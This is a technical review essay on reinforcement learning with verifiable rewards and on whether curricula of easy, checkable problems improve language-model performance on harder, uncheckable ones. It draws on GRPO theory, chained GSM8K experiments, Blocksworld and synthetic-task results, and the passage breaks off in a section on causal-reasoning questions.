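# Training on Easy Problems with Checkable Answers to Improve Performance on Harder Problems That Cannot Be Checked

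## The method and what would show that it works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers can be checked by a computer program, called the verifier. The verifier compares a final number with a stored answer or runs code against a set of tests, and training then makes the successful attempts more likely. RLVR suits mathematics and programming best because checks there are exact and take little computation. Much of the other work people want from language models has no such check, so researchers have asked whether training on easy, checkable problems also makes a model better at harder problems that nobody can check.

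GSM8K is a collection of American school word problems with about 7,500 training questions. A typical one asks what a man pays in a year for a driving service, and the answer is a single number. A model can attempt the question a hundred times, and a program can mark every attempt at almost no cost. Questions of the sort that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises about AI safety research cannot be marked this way. One example is how much an experiment on a specially built test model reveals about whether the next generation of AI agents will covertly pursue goals of their own. Experts may disagree about the answer, and there is no reference answer to compare a model's attempts with, so a developer cannot reward them as it can for the driving question.

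The research question may still have a right answer. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (Simon, Eble and Radons, 2026) makes this point formally. It defines R as the set of all pairs (x, y) in which y is a valid solution to problem x. In any subject, a function that returns 1 for pairs in R and 0 for all other pairs exists by definition. A verifier is a deterministic procedure that computes this function and finishes on every input. There is a verifier for school arithmetic but not for the judgement about the experiment, which has at best the function.

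### One training step

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training openly released language models. Previously, the usual practice was to train a second model, the reward model, on people's preferences between answers and use it to score the first model's output. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A penalty, which grows as the model drifts from its starting point, is subtracted from this score. The training set held about 30,000 prompts from GSM8K, the MATH set of competition problems, and instructions with constraints that a program can test. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, a verification function gives the same answer the same score every time, takes very little compute to run, and is hard to game as long as it measures what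 one actually wants.

Many RLVR runs use an algorithm with the name group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, at first with a learned reward model doing the scoring. The literature refers to the model in training as the policy, since the mathematics treats it as a rule for producing attempts. One step goes like this:

1. The policy writes a group of attempts at the same problem. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
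2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt. The difference is that attempt's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the group has eight attempts and two of them are right. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and the policy moves toward whatever the two correct attempts did. If all eight are wrong, the average is 0 and every advantage is 0. The problem then contributes nothing to the update, apart from the drift penalty, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. (A group with eight correct attempts also contributes nothing, but there the model had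 little left to learn.)

This is awkward because the problems that produce all-fail groups are often the ones a developer most wants the model to learn. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, uses the term "dead zone" for them and describes roughly how the signal fades as problems get harder. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the total contribution of the correct attempts to the training signal scales with p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01 it is about a twenty-fifth of the peak. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes more generally that a verifier removes most of the noise from the reward, but the main difficulty then becomes finding any success to reward.

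The zero comes from comparing each attempt with the group average, though, and failures can still provide some information. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group average with a fixed threshold, so every wrong attempt scores −1 even when all of them are wrong. Pushing the policy away from these failures then raises, at least locally, the chance that one of the next attempts succeeds. The proof assumes that small changes to the parameters affect the model's chance of success, and if they don't, an all-fail group still gives no direction for the update.

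Experimenters often measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@16 of about 15% and a pass@64 of about 47%. The measure helps distinguish two kinds of improvement. When pass@1 rises and pass@64 stays the same, the model has probably become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. A rise in pass@64 is better evidence that it can solve problems it could not solve before. In Beliaev's experiments, ordinary GRPO left roughly 65% of a set of hard mathematics problems without a correct answer in sixteen attempts.

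Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) avoids the dead zone because the developer supplies worked solutions and trains the model to reproduce them, so the model can learn from a problem it has never solved itself. But someone has to be able to produce those solutions. Neither method can train on a problem that has no solution to copy and no check to pass, so any improvement on such a problem has to come from training on something else.

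### Three meanings of "harder"

Papers on this subject use "harder" to mean at least three things, and a result about one may provide little evidence about the others.

The simplest way to vary a problem's difficulty is to change its size. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a model the description of a star-shaped graph, a hub with several branches, and asked for the path from the hub to a named endpoint. With five branches of length five, the task is fairly easy for a small model to learn. With ten branches of length ten, it is much harder, but the same procedure (follow a branch to the end, go back, try the next) solves both. A program can check the answer at any size.

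"Harder" can also mean a more difficult problem in the same subject, still with an exact answer. MATH sorts its competition problems into five levels, and a level 5 problem may need an idea that no level 2 problem needs. Difficulty in this sense is partly a matter of opinion. It can be measured by school grade, experts' ratings or the number of reasoning steps, and Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that seven such measures differed a good deal from one another.

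Finally, the harder problem may be a different kind of task that has no exact check. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, divide tasks into crisp ones, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, and fuzzy ones, where the criteria are unclear. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if it is hard to say exactly how. On others, which they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed. Collecting more opinions on these may not help much, because people tend to make errors in the same direction.

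I would expect most confusion about the evidence to arise here, and Bowkis and colleagues give a good example of it.

People can judge writing tolerably well, so developers can train language models on it directly with human feedback. Bowkis and colleagues think this explains why models already write well better than transfer from training on mathematics and code does. Good writing is therefore weak evidence that such training would improve research judgements that people grade badly.

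### How far the verifier reaches

A curriculum sets the difficulty of the problems a model trains on at each stage. Its most important feature here is whether the verifier can check answers to every problem in it.

In a fully checked curriculum, the hard problems have verifiers too, and the easy ones provide rewards when the model cannot yet solve any hard ones. Prakash and Buvanesh trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find paths in ten-by-ten graphs with four reinforcement learning methods, including three designed for scarce rewards. It never found a correct path with any of them. When they made half of the training set five-by-five graphs and used the plain algorithm unchanged, the model learned the large graphs as well. The easy graphs produced the first rewards, some of the skill carried over, and occasional successes on the large graphs then earned rewards too.

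Beliaev gets a similar effect by temporarily making the hard problems easier. His method gives the model the start of a reference solution, adjusts how much it gives so that about half of the attempts succeed, and withdraws this help before training ends. On hard problems outside the training set, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 2.1 times the accuracy of ordinary GRPO, with the same training compute and the same mix of problems, which included a small share from GSM8K. This curriculum is also fully checked, and it is demanding because every hard problem in training needs both a verifier and a worked solution.

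In a partly checked curriculum, the verifier works only up to some level of difficulty, and the model never earns a reward above it. Prakash and Buvanesh also have a case of this. For another experiment, they trained a helper model on five-by-five graphs alone, and it solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten graphs. A second helper, trained on an equal mixture of both sizes, solved about 85%. So on this task most of the gain came without any reward on large graphs, and checking the large graphs added another 20 points. This is encouraging, but it concerns one small model, and the harder problems were harder only because the graphs were larger.

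Distinguishing the two curricula matters because the claims made for them differ greatly in strength. The finding that easy problems help a model learn hard problems with verifiers is useful to anyone training a model, but it isn't yet evidence about problems that will never have a verifier.

Interest in partly checked training predates RLVR and comes from work on scalable oversight, the problem of giving a good training signal on work that people cannot judge reliably or without too much time or expense. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave the example of an office-cleaning robot whose user would need hours to inspect the result properly. It proposed studying agents that see their reward on only a small fraction of episodes but are scored on all of them, and suggested starting with a random 10%, which would include hard episodes as well as easy ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*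 (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) described a harder case, in which only the easy examples have reliable labels, and called this "easy-to-hard generalization". According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), theorists mostly assumed an AI that could already compute the right answers and asked how a person might confirm them, which leaves open how training gets a model to learn the right function.

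### Withholding the answers

Researchers can't score a model on problems whose answers can't be checked, so they simulate the situation using hard problems with known answers, which they withhold during training. The model trains on easy problems with answers and may also see the hard questions, but it receives no rewards or worked solutions for them. After training, the researchers use the withheld answers to count how many hard problems the model got right. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, for example, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) supplied solutions for levels 1 to 3 of MATH and only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

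The final score means little unless it is compared with a floor, usually the same model's score without the easy training, and a ceiling, usually its score after training on hard problems with their answers. Suppose the model solves 40% of the hard problems at the start, 55% after training on easy problems and 60% after training on hard ones. Easy training then produces three quarters of the gain from hard training. Without the floor, a reader might credit the whole 55% to the easy problems, even though the model could already solve 40% before training on them.

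A related design uses people with different levels of expertise instead of problems with different levels of difficulty. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a version of sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. In sandwiching, the model knows more about a subject than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and experts grade the result only at the end. Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions so that they could grade the results against stored answers instead of using experts.

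A positive result from a withheld-answer experiment shows that a model can improve on hard problems without rewards or solutions for them, and by how much. If the result is negative and skill doesn't carry over from level 3 to level 5 problems in the same subject, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to research judgements.

Still, problems with hidden answers differ from problems with no available answers, mostly in ways that make the experiment easier than the real case. Language models first learn from a huge amount of human text, which includes plenty of work at the "hard" level. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. A little training on easy problems may be enough to get a model to use college-level chemistry it has already read, but it may help much less with knowledge that no one has written down.

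Researchers can also let the answers to the hard problems influence the experiment. Burns and colleagues say they checked their results against the true labels many times while developing their methods, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Choosing when to stop training can leak the same information. The *Tulu 3* team saved a version of the model every 40 to 100 steps and kept the one that did best on a set of development tests. That is normal practice, but if the development tests include hard problems, the researchers have used the hard answers to choose the model. They could not do this if the hard problems were truly uncheckable.

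A hard problem with an exact answer is still a crisp task, so a MATH experiment can show transfer to harder mathematics, but extending that result to work without an exact check takes further argument. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two closer stand-ins for such work: tasks that an expert can judge and a layperson cannot, and research questions whose answers came out after the model's training data ends. Both involve judgement and have a ground truth that the experimenter can hold back. If no expert can grade a task even afterwards, there is no direct way to measure whether the skill has carried over. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, an essay that accompanied the work of Burns and colleagues, calls relying on transfer in such cases a "leap of faith" that its author would rather not take.

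## Mathematical arguments for starting with easy problems

Several papers formalize the idea that easy problems can supply a model's first rewards. They derive how fast the training signal fades as problems get harder and how much computation a curriculum saves. Nearly all of their proofs assume a verifier at every level of difficulty, including the hardest, so they do not cover training where the hard problems cannot be checked.

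### Chaining school problems

In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) make hard problems by joining easy questions from GSM8K, using the answer to each as a number in the next. In one example, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, so she makes $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times as much, or $100. She has half the money, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice that, so she still needs $5. James then writes a letter of that many pages to each of two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. The model gets all three questions in one prompt and earns a reward only if its final answer is right.

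The chains get harder only by getting longer. A program can compute the correct answer at any length, so every answer can be checked without anyone writing new solutions, which makes the method inexpensive. It also means that the training never includes a problem whose answer can't be checked.

The main experiments used Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Before training, it solved 82.79% of single questions. If it solved each step in a chain independently at that rate, it would solve 0.8279⁵, or about 39%, of five-step chains, but it solved 3.57%. The shortfall was already large at two steps, where the model solved 35% of chains instead of the expected 69%.

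Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains need skills that single questions don't exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate results. They describe this with a recursion:

s_j = p · σ_j · s_(j−1), with s_0 = 1

Here s_j is the probability that the work is still correct after step j, and p is the model's reliability on a single question. The factor σ_j, which lies between 0 and 1, accounts for the extra demands of working at depth j. The first step has no extra demands, so σ_1 is 1.

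The measured accuracies imply that σ_2 to σ_5 are roughly 0.51, 0.69, 0.40 and 0.64. These estimates are crude and don't fall steadily with depth. In practice, σ_j reflects everything that single-question accuracy doesn't explain, perhaps including the unusual numbers that substitution sometimes produces. Under the recursion, if σ_2 stays at 0.51, even perfect accuracy on single questions would leave two-step accuracy at 51%.

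### How quickly the signal fades

The proof concerns a simplified algorithm related to GRPO. Each update is an average over N attempts, so it is noisy. Its signal-to-noise ratio is the squared size of the expected update divided by the variance around it. Motwani and colleagues show that, for long chains, this ratio grows in proportion to N · s_h, the expected number of successful attempts in the batch, where s_h is the probability of solving a chain of length h. An update with a ratio of 1 achieves at least half of the improvement that their analysis guarantees without noise, and the guarantee falls to about an eleventh when the ratio is 0.1.

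If each step succeeds half the time, a five-step chain succeeds once in 32 attempts and a twenty-step chain about once in a million. Training directly on chains of length H therefore needs a batch that grows exponentially with H. Even with a huge batch, each update would improve the model only slightly, because the improvement available without noise also shrinks exponentially with H.

A staged curriculum avoids this by training on one-step problems first, then two-step chains, and so on. In the theorem, the model moves on from length k only when step k succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. The developer picks ε so that the model completes all H steps at some target rate. For twenty steps and a target of 50%, each step has to be about 96.6% reliable. When the model reaches a new length, it usually gets the earlier steps right, so it often gets to practise the new one. The batch size needed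 now grows only in proportion to H. The total number of samples grows polynomially, as long as the gradient for each step doesn't shrink toward zero too fast as the model masters that step.

Rewarding the model after every correct step would give the same scaling, so a staged curriculum can replace expensive line-by-line grading of the model's working.

The theorem assumes a reward at every length up to H, so starting with short chains does not replace the verifier for the final answer. It also assumes that each depth has its own separate parameters, so training on shorter chains cannot change σ_j at a greater depth or improve the extra skills that depth demands. Such training can still help with longer chains by raising p, which is common to all depths and counts at every step, and by making the early steps of each long chain more reliable.

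The experiments show how training on easier problems gets a model out of the dead zone. Training on chains of up to four steps raised accuracy on five-step chains from 3.57% to 9.23%, before the model had trained on any five-step chains. This raises the chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts from 1 − 0.9643⁸, about 25%, to 1 − 0.9077⁸, about 54%. For the groups of sixteen used in the actual runs, the chance rises from 44% to 79%. These calculations assume that all five-step chains are equally difficult. If some are much easier than others, the successes cluster on those and more groups fail completely.

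### What the chained problems taught

Motwani and colleagues trained for 200 steps at each length and compared the result with three runs that used the same total computation. One run trained only on single questions, one only on five-step chains, and one on all five lengths in equal proportion from the start. The table shows the percent accuracy on chains built from GSM8K's test questions.

| Training | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
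|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.79 | 35.06 | 20.07 | 6.70 | 3.57 |
| Single questions only | 86.80 | 37.14 | 21.43 | 6.70 | 3.87 |
| Five-step chains only | 82.71 | 43.36 | 20.41 | 3.22 | 1.49 |
| Uniform mixture | 82.80 | 12.66 | 2.04 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Stages up to two steps | 85.92 | 56.22 | 28.57 | 12.06 | 6.25 |
| Stages up to four steps | 85.48 | 57.05 | 40.14 | 18.23 | 9.23 |
| Stages up to five steps | 85.97 | 58.51 | 36.39 | 18.77 | 9.82 |

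The run on single questions clearly failed to transfer, since the model got better at the questions it practised but hardly any better at chains. The five-step scores are all multiples of 1/336, which suggests a test of 336 chains. If so, the extra practice took the model from 12 correct chains to 13.

Training on two-step chains helped much more, raising two-step accuracy to 56%. Perfect single-question accuracy would have allowed only 51%, so the model must have improved at something specific to chains.

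In the five-step column, the number of correct chains rose from 12 to 31 without any reward on five-step chains, and the final stage, which did reward them, added only two more. This apparent transfer seems to come from the model reaching the fifth step with the right number more often, rather than from the fifth step becoming more reliable. Five-step accuracy was 53% of four-step accuracy before training and 51% after training on up to four steps. This comparison is rough because each length has its own test chains, but it agrees with the theorem's assumption that training on shorter chains doesn't change σ at the new depth.

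Accuracy also rose on longer chains, which no run trained on, from 0% to 3.53% at six steps, from 0.79% to 3.17% at seven and from 0% to 2.22% at eight. This advantage remained when the model had 128 attempts at each chain, whereas ordinary training on GSM8K gave no lasting advantage over the untrained model. Motwani and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned new abilities and did not just use old ones more reliably.

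The result for the uniform mixture is harder to explain. According to the theory, training on it should be about H times slower than the staged curriculum, because only one batch in H has the useful length. In the experiment, it made the model much worse than no training. But Prakash and Buvanesh got good results from an equal mixture of small and large graphs, and Mordig and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from ordering in their synthetic tasks. The drop in performance may therefore come from something particular to these runs.

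The staged runs didn't follow the theorem closely either. They moved to the next stage after a fixed number of training steps, when the second step of the chain was only about 65% reliable, far from mastered. The experiments support the general idea that training on short chains makes long ones learnable, but they don't test the exponential saving.

Another experiment used 50 four-step chains instead of 100 and made up the number with shorter ones. The model reached 16.1% on four-step chains instead of 16.6%, and training took about 24% more tokens. Extra computation on easy problems can therefore replace some of the hard ones, although every version still included some four-step chains with rewards.

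The transfer to competition mathematics is more relevant to problems that the verifier cannot check, since the model received no rewards for competition problems. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, rose from 64.2% to 69.2%, compared with 66.2% for ordinary training on single GSM8K questions. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, accuracy rose from 5.10% to 10.52%, compared with 6.88% for ordinary training. On the 2025 AIME, it rose from 1.77% to 3.02%, compared with 2.71% for ordinary training.

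A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the doubling on the 2024 papers means about 3.2 correct answers per run instead of 1.5. On the 2025 papers, the curriculum's advantage over ordinary training is about a tenth of a problem. The MATH-500 result is less dramatic but probably more reliable. The gains suggest that training on long chains of school questions helps a little more with harder mathematics than training on the same questions separately.

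The theorem doesn't predict this, because a competition problem isn't a chain of school questions. Motwani and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They drew the calculations in each problem as a graph and found that the newly solved 2024 problems were deeper than those the model could already solve (10.3 levels against 6.75) but narrower. Practice on long, simple chains might produce this pattern, though the comparison covers only a handful of problems. Results outside mathematics were uneven. Accuracy on propositional logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while accuracy on geometry tasks fell from 3.7% to 2.6%.

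### When easy problems get in the way

A model trained in a strict sequence of stages may forget earlier skills, or it may learn habits from easy problems that fail on hard ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (Parashar, Gui and colleagues, 2025) addresses both risks with a method called E2H Reasoner. The method draws problems at random from four levels of difficulty and gradually shifts the odds toward the harder levels. A fifth, still harder level is used only in the final test.

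Their first theorem limits how far the trained model can fall short of the best possible performance on the final task:

shortfall ≤ training errors over all stages + Σ ‖Q*_K − Q*_k‖, summed over k = 1 to K − 1

K is the number of stages, and Q*_k is the value, on stage k, of writing a given next token and then continuing optimally. The training errors come from limited updates and imprecise estimates of these values, and better training can reduce them. The second sum measures how much the best behaviour on each easier stage differs in value from the best behaviour on the final one. More training doesn't reduce this sum, so the bound stays loose if the best choices on easy problems differ from those on hard ones.

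This bound alone gives no reason to use a curriculum. Training directly on the hard task takes a single stage, so the second sum is empty and the bound is tighter if the training errors are no larger than with a curriculum.

The argument for the curriculum comes from a second theorem, about the number of samples training needs. It assumes that each easier stage can tolerate a larger error and has a smaller constant for the difficulty of estimating values, so each stage needs fewer samples than the next by a fixed factor. In Parashar and colleagues' three-stage example, the two easier stages need about 26% and 51% as many samples as the last, so the whole curriculum needs 1.77 times as many as its final stage. They set the number for direct training at 1.8 times that stage, which is only slightly more than the curriculum needs.

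But the 1.8 is an assumption that isn't derived from any property of easy and hard problems, and at 1.7 the curriculum would need more samples than training without it. The theorem shows only that a curriculum saves samples if it reduces the number needed in the final stage by more than the earlier stages use. It leaves open the main question here, which is whether easy problems do this.

The other assumptions are more routine. The value estimates have bounded errors, each update nearly maximises the estimated value, and the training samples cover the situations that matter in the task. The sample count also assumes that the estimates are linear in a fixed set of features. The experiments use GRPO, which doesn't estimate these values. Every stage, including the last, has its own reward, so the theorem concerns a curriculum in which every stage is checked.

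The experiments are more informative than the bounds. One task is Blocksworld, in which the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Training used puzzles that take one, two, four or six moves, and puzzles that take eight were held out. The table shows accuracy in percent for two sizes of Qwen-2.5.

| Training | 1.5B, six moves | 1.5B, eight moves | 3B, six moves | 3B, eight moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
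| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Six-move puzzles only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 72.4 | 48.3 |
| Equal mixture throughout | 21.1 | 2.6 | 38.3 | 14.6 |
| Strict sequence of levels | 5.8 | 0.7 | 42.1 | 20.5 |
| Slow fade of easy puzzles | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 22.5 |
| Best faster fade | 32.9 | 7.3 | 53.3 | 23.2 |

The smaller model learned nothing from six-move puzzles alone, but adding easier ones allowed it to start learning. Timing also mattered. The slow fade and the equal mixture both used 3,200 puzzles from each level, but after the slow fade the model couldn't solve any six-move puzzles. Parashar and colleagues think it had overfitted to the easy levels, where short answers and simple patterns earn full rewards. Their faster schedules move through the easy puzzles early and spend more of the training on difficult ones. So a developer may need easy problems at the start and still harm the model's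 performance by keeping them too long.

How much time on easy problems is too much varies by task. The faster schedule has two settings, and the best combination for Blocksworld was not the best for Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Parashar and colleagues tried three combinations and reported the best one for each task. A developer whose hard problems can't be checked couldn't choose a schedule this way.

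The larger model is a counterexample to the whole approach, because training it only on six-move puzzles beat every curriculum by a wide margin, even on the eight-move puzzles it had never seen. It started with a 1% success rate, so about 8% of its groups of eight attempts would contain a success, which may have been enough for direct training to work. But a Llama model of similar size also started at 1% and ended at zero after the same training, so the starting success rate evidently doesn't determine whether direct training will work.

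The held-out MATH problems were those at level 5. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 8.2% of them before training and 28.6% after training that shifted slowly from level 1 to level 4 problems, with no reward on any level 5 problem. Part of the gain may come from better formatting, since the training also rewarded answers in the required form. Direct training on level 5, which should have given the upper limit, lowered accuracy to 3.7%.

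### Letting the model choose its problems

In an autocurriculum, the model's own results determine which problems it trains on next. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can greatly reduce the resources needed for training. The method builds on boosting, an older technique for combining many mediocre models into an accurate one. The first model trains until it is right about three quarters of the time. The verifier then identifies problems that this model gets wrong, and a second model trains on a sample weighted toward them. After several rounds, the models vote on each answer.

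The number of attempts that reinforcement learning requires depends on how often the starting model already produces correct reasoning. Suppose it writes the correct chain of reasoning at least once in C attempts on every problem, and the developer wants a final error rate of ε. Let d measure the complexity of the class of models. Leaving out constants and logarithms, training without an autocurriculum requires about d · C/ε generated attempts, and the autocurriculum reduces this to d · C + d/ε. With C = 1,000 and ε = 1%, the number of attempts falls from about 100,000 · d to 1,100 · d. The d · C term, which covers the initial search for correct reasoning, hardly grows as the accuracy target rises.

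For supervised fine-tuning, the number of worked solutions that a teacher has to supply similarly falls from about d/ε to about d, because the teacher provides them only where the model needs them. The verifier still has to check the model's answers on the larger set.

The reinforcement learning theorem has strict conditions. It requires a perfect verifier that covers every problem, exactly one correct answer to each problem, and a model class that includes a model that answers every problem correctly. The models must also be deterministic, so each always gives the same answer to the same problem. The supervised fine-tuning theorem has a version for models that sample their answers, but that version guarantees only that, on each of most problems, the model is correct at least 60% of the time.

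The important condition here is that the starting model can already solve every problem occasionally. Where it can't, Rajaraman and colleagues write that their approach "simply gives up". The theorem also gives no reason to begin with easy problems, since it makes no assumption about difficulty and its savings come from skipping problems the model has already learned.

### From short problems to long ones

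The sequel, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), drops the assumption that the model sometimes solves the full problem. It studies calculations in which a fixed rule computes each state from only the previous state and the next input, such as adding a list of numbers on a clock face. Any stretch of a long calculation is therefore itself a complete short calculation.

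Suppose a model gets a ten-step block right once in ten attempts. To get a hundred steps right, it would need ten successes in a row, which happens once in ten billion attempts. The algorithm instead guesses the first block until the verifier confirms a guess, then starts the second block from the confirmed state, and so on. This takes about ten guesses per block. The algorithm then trains a model of short blocks on the results and applies that model repeatedly to solve the whole problem. The starting model therefore has to be competent only on short blocks, which is an exponentially weaker requirement than being able to solve the whole problem at once.

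This proves that training on easy problems can enable a model to solve hard ones that it would otherwise almost never solve. But the training method needs more checking than ordinary RLVR, because the verifier has to confirm intermediate states as well as final answers, at every length up to the longest. For a mathematical proof, that would be like having someone confirm every tenth line.

One part of the argument does extend past the verifier. Suppose a long problem consists of L blocks and a model errs on at most a fraction 1/(4L) of such blocks. Applying the model L times then gives a wrong final answer at most a quarter of the time, since the total chance of an error can't exceed the sum of the chances for each block. For ten blocks, the model may err on at most 2.5% of them. This step uses no reward on the long problem. It is a guarantee of transfer from short problems to long ones,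 for calculations that divide neatly into blocks of the same kind. (Self-improving transformers, which train on their own answers to slightly longer problems, try to achieve something like this without the guarantee.)

The model has to be reliable on the blocks as they occur inside long problems, and the school questions show how easily this condition can fail. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct got 17.21% of single questions wrong. If it had been equally reliable on each question inside a five-question chain, its chance of making an error somewhere in the chain would have been at most 86%, however the errors were related, and it would have solved at least 14% of the chains. It solved 3.57%. The questions must therefore have been harder for the model inside a chain than on their own. A developer who could check only single questions would have measured 82.79% accuracy and would not have seen the drop.

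## Synthetic tasks with adjustable difficulty

The chained school questions got harder in ways that length alone doesn't explain, but researchers can build tasks in which each extra step closely resembles the one before. A program generates problems of any size along with their answers, so researchers can reward a model only on small problems and still grade it on large ones.

The design is older than RLVR. *DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) describes small networks that learn on simple mazes and then solve harder ones by repeating the same computation more times. A language model has no such built-in loop and has to write out the extra steps, so it needs a procedure it can keep applying.

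### More steps of the same kind

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) uses arithmetic stories that grow by one person at a time. In a two-step example, Joshua has 15 metres of rope and receives 14 more from Chris. He then has 5 metres more than Alex, so Alex has 24. The curriculum is partly checked, because the models earned rewards only on problems of one to five steps but were tested on problems of up to 18 steps.

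The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training with GRPO. The long problems are those with 11 to 18 steps.

| Model | Five steps, before | Long problems, before | Long problems, random order | Long problems, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39 | 3 | 27 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75 | 44 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 66 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98 | 69 | 75 | 76 |

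Llama-3.2-3B roughly doubled its accuracy on problems at least twice as long as any it had trained on. Before training, the model solved 75% of five-step problems, which implies about 94.4% reliability per step. If it were equally reliable on every step of a longer problem, it would solve about 44% of the long problems, which it did. This suggests that the long problems were hard for this model mainly because they had more steps to get wrong, and that it could learn to make mistakes less often by practising on short ones.

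The match is partly luck, and the other models did worse than the same calculation predicts. After training, Llama-3.2-1B solved 90% of five-step problems, so it should have solved about 74% of the long ones, but it solved only 27%. Even so, this shortfall is proportionally much smaller than the one Motwani and colleagues found in their five-step chains before training.

Mordig and colleagues didn't train any model on the long problems, so these gains can't be compared with those from direct training. This hardly matters for Llama-3.2-3B, which had at most 13 points left to gain. But it would be useful to know whether training on long problems would have taken the two smallest models much past 30%.

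Two other tasks gave mixed results. In one, the model adds up what several people own. Llama-3.2-1B trained on problems with two to ten people, and its accuracy on problems with 16 or more rose from about zero to 53%. The gains were smaller on a logic puzzle about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, with three to six characters in training and seven to ten in the test. Each new character doubles the number of possible answers, and one character's claim may make sense only in light of another's, so solving a longer puzzle takes more than adding a step to the solution of a shorter one.

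Mordig and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. On the addition and knights tasks, this sometimes left a model less accurate on large problems than before fine-tuning. They suspect that the models memorised the form of the solutions. The comparison with reinforcement learning is not quite even, because supervised fine-tuning trained only a small set of added parameters, while reinforcement learning adjusted the whole model.

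### Including easy problems and putting them first

The last two columns of the table are nearly identical, and the same was true across the rest of the study. Mordig and colleagues compared random order with four schedules: easy to hard, hard to easy, a range of difficulty that widened from the easy end, and one that widened from the hard end. Every schedule had the same number of updates. None was consistently better than random order for any model, task or training method.

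This seems to conflict with the results of Motwani and colleagues, whose staged curriculum worked while a uniform mixture of the same chain lengths made the model worse, possibly because the models started at different levels. Llama-3.2-3B already solved three quarters of the hardest arithmetic stories in its training set, so it could earn rewards at every level from the start, and ordering the problems by difficulty added little. Motwani and colleagues' model solved fewer than 4% of its hardest chains, so it might have needed the easier ones first.

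The addition task tests this explanation, because Llama-3.2-1B started almost as badly there. The table shows its accuracy in percent on the four hardest training levels.

| People in the problem | Before | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 97 | 98 |
| 8 | 9 | 98 | 96 |
| 9 | 5 | 97 | 95 |
| 10 | 4 | 94 | 94 |

Random order worked as well as the curriculum even where the model initially solved only 4% of the hard problems, so a low starting success rate is not enough to make the order matter. Both mixtures also included plenty of easier problems that provided early rewards. Llama-3.2-1B solved 59% of problems with up to six people, and Motwani and colleagues' model solved 83% of single questions and 35% of two-step chains.

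Scarce rewards also can't explain why Motwani and colleagues' model got much worse when trained on the mixture. If hard problems produce no signal, the model should learn slowly and stay close to where it started. The decline looks more like the result of an unstable training run than a general effect of mixing, although only repeating the run could confirm this.

The null result is only about order, because every schedule that Mordig and colleagues tried included the easy problems. It is compatible with the finding of Prakash and Buvanesh, whose model learned to solve large graphs only when small ones were mixed into the training set. Together, the two studies suggest that a developer should include easy problems but needn't worry much about when the model sees them, at least when the problems differ only in size.

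Mordig and colleagues tested only fixed schedules, on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and compared only the final results. A curriculum that adapts to the model's progress might still do better, or reach the same accuracy sooner.

### What the model can already do

Easy problems can provide early rewards, but the model has to earn them with methods that also help on harder problems. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when its methods don't help on those problems.

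Their questions concern networks of ten variables, each equal to 0 or 1. The prompt lists which variables influence which and gives a table of probabilities for each. There are three types of question:

- An association question asks for the probabilities of one variable after someone observes another.
- An intervention question asks for them after someone sets another variable to a chosen value.
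- A counterfactual question asks what would have happened under a different setting, given what someone actually observed.

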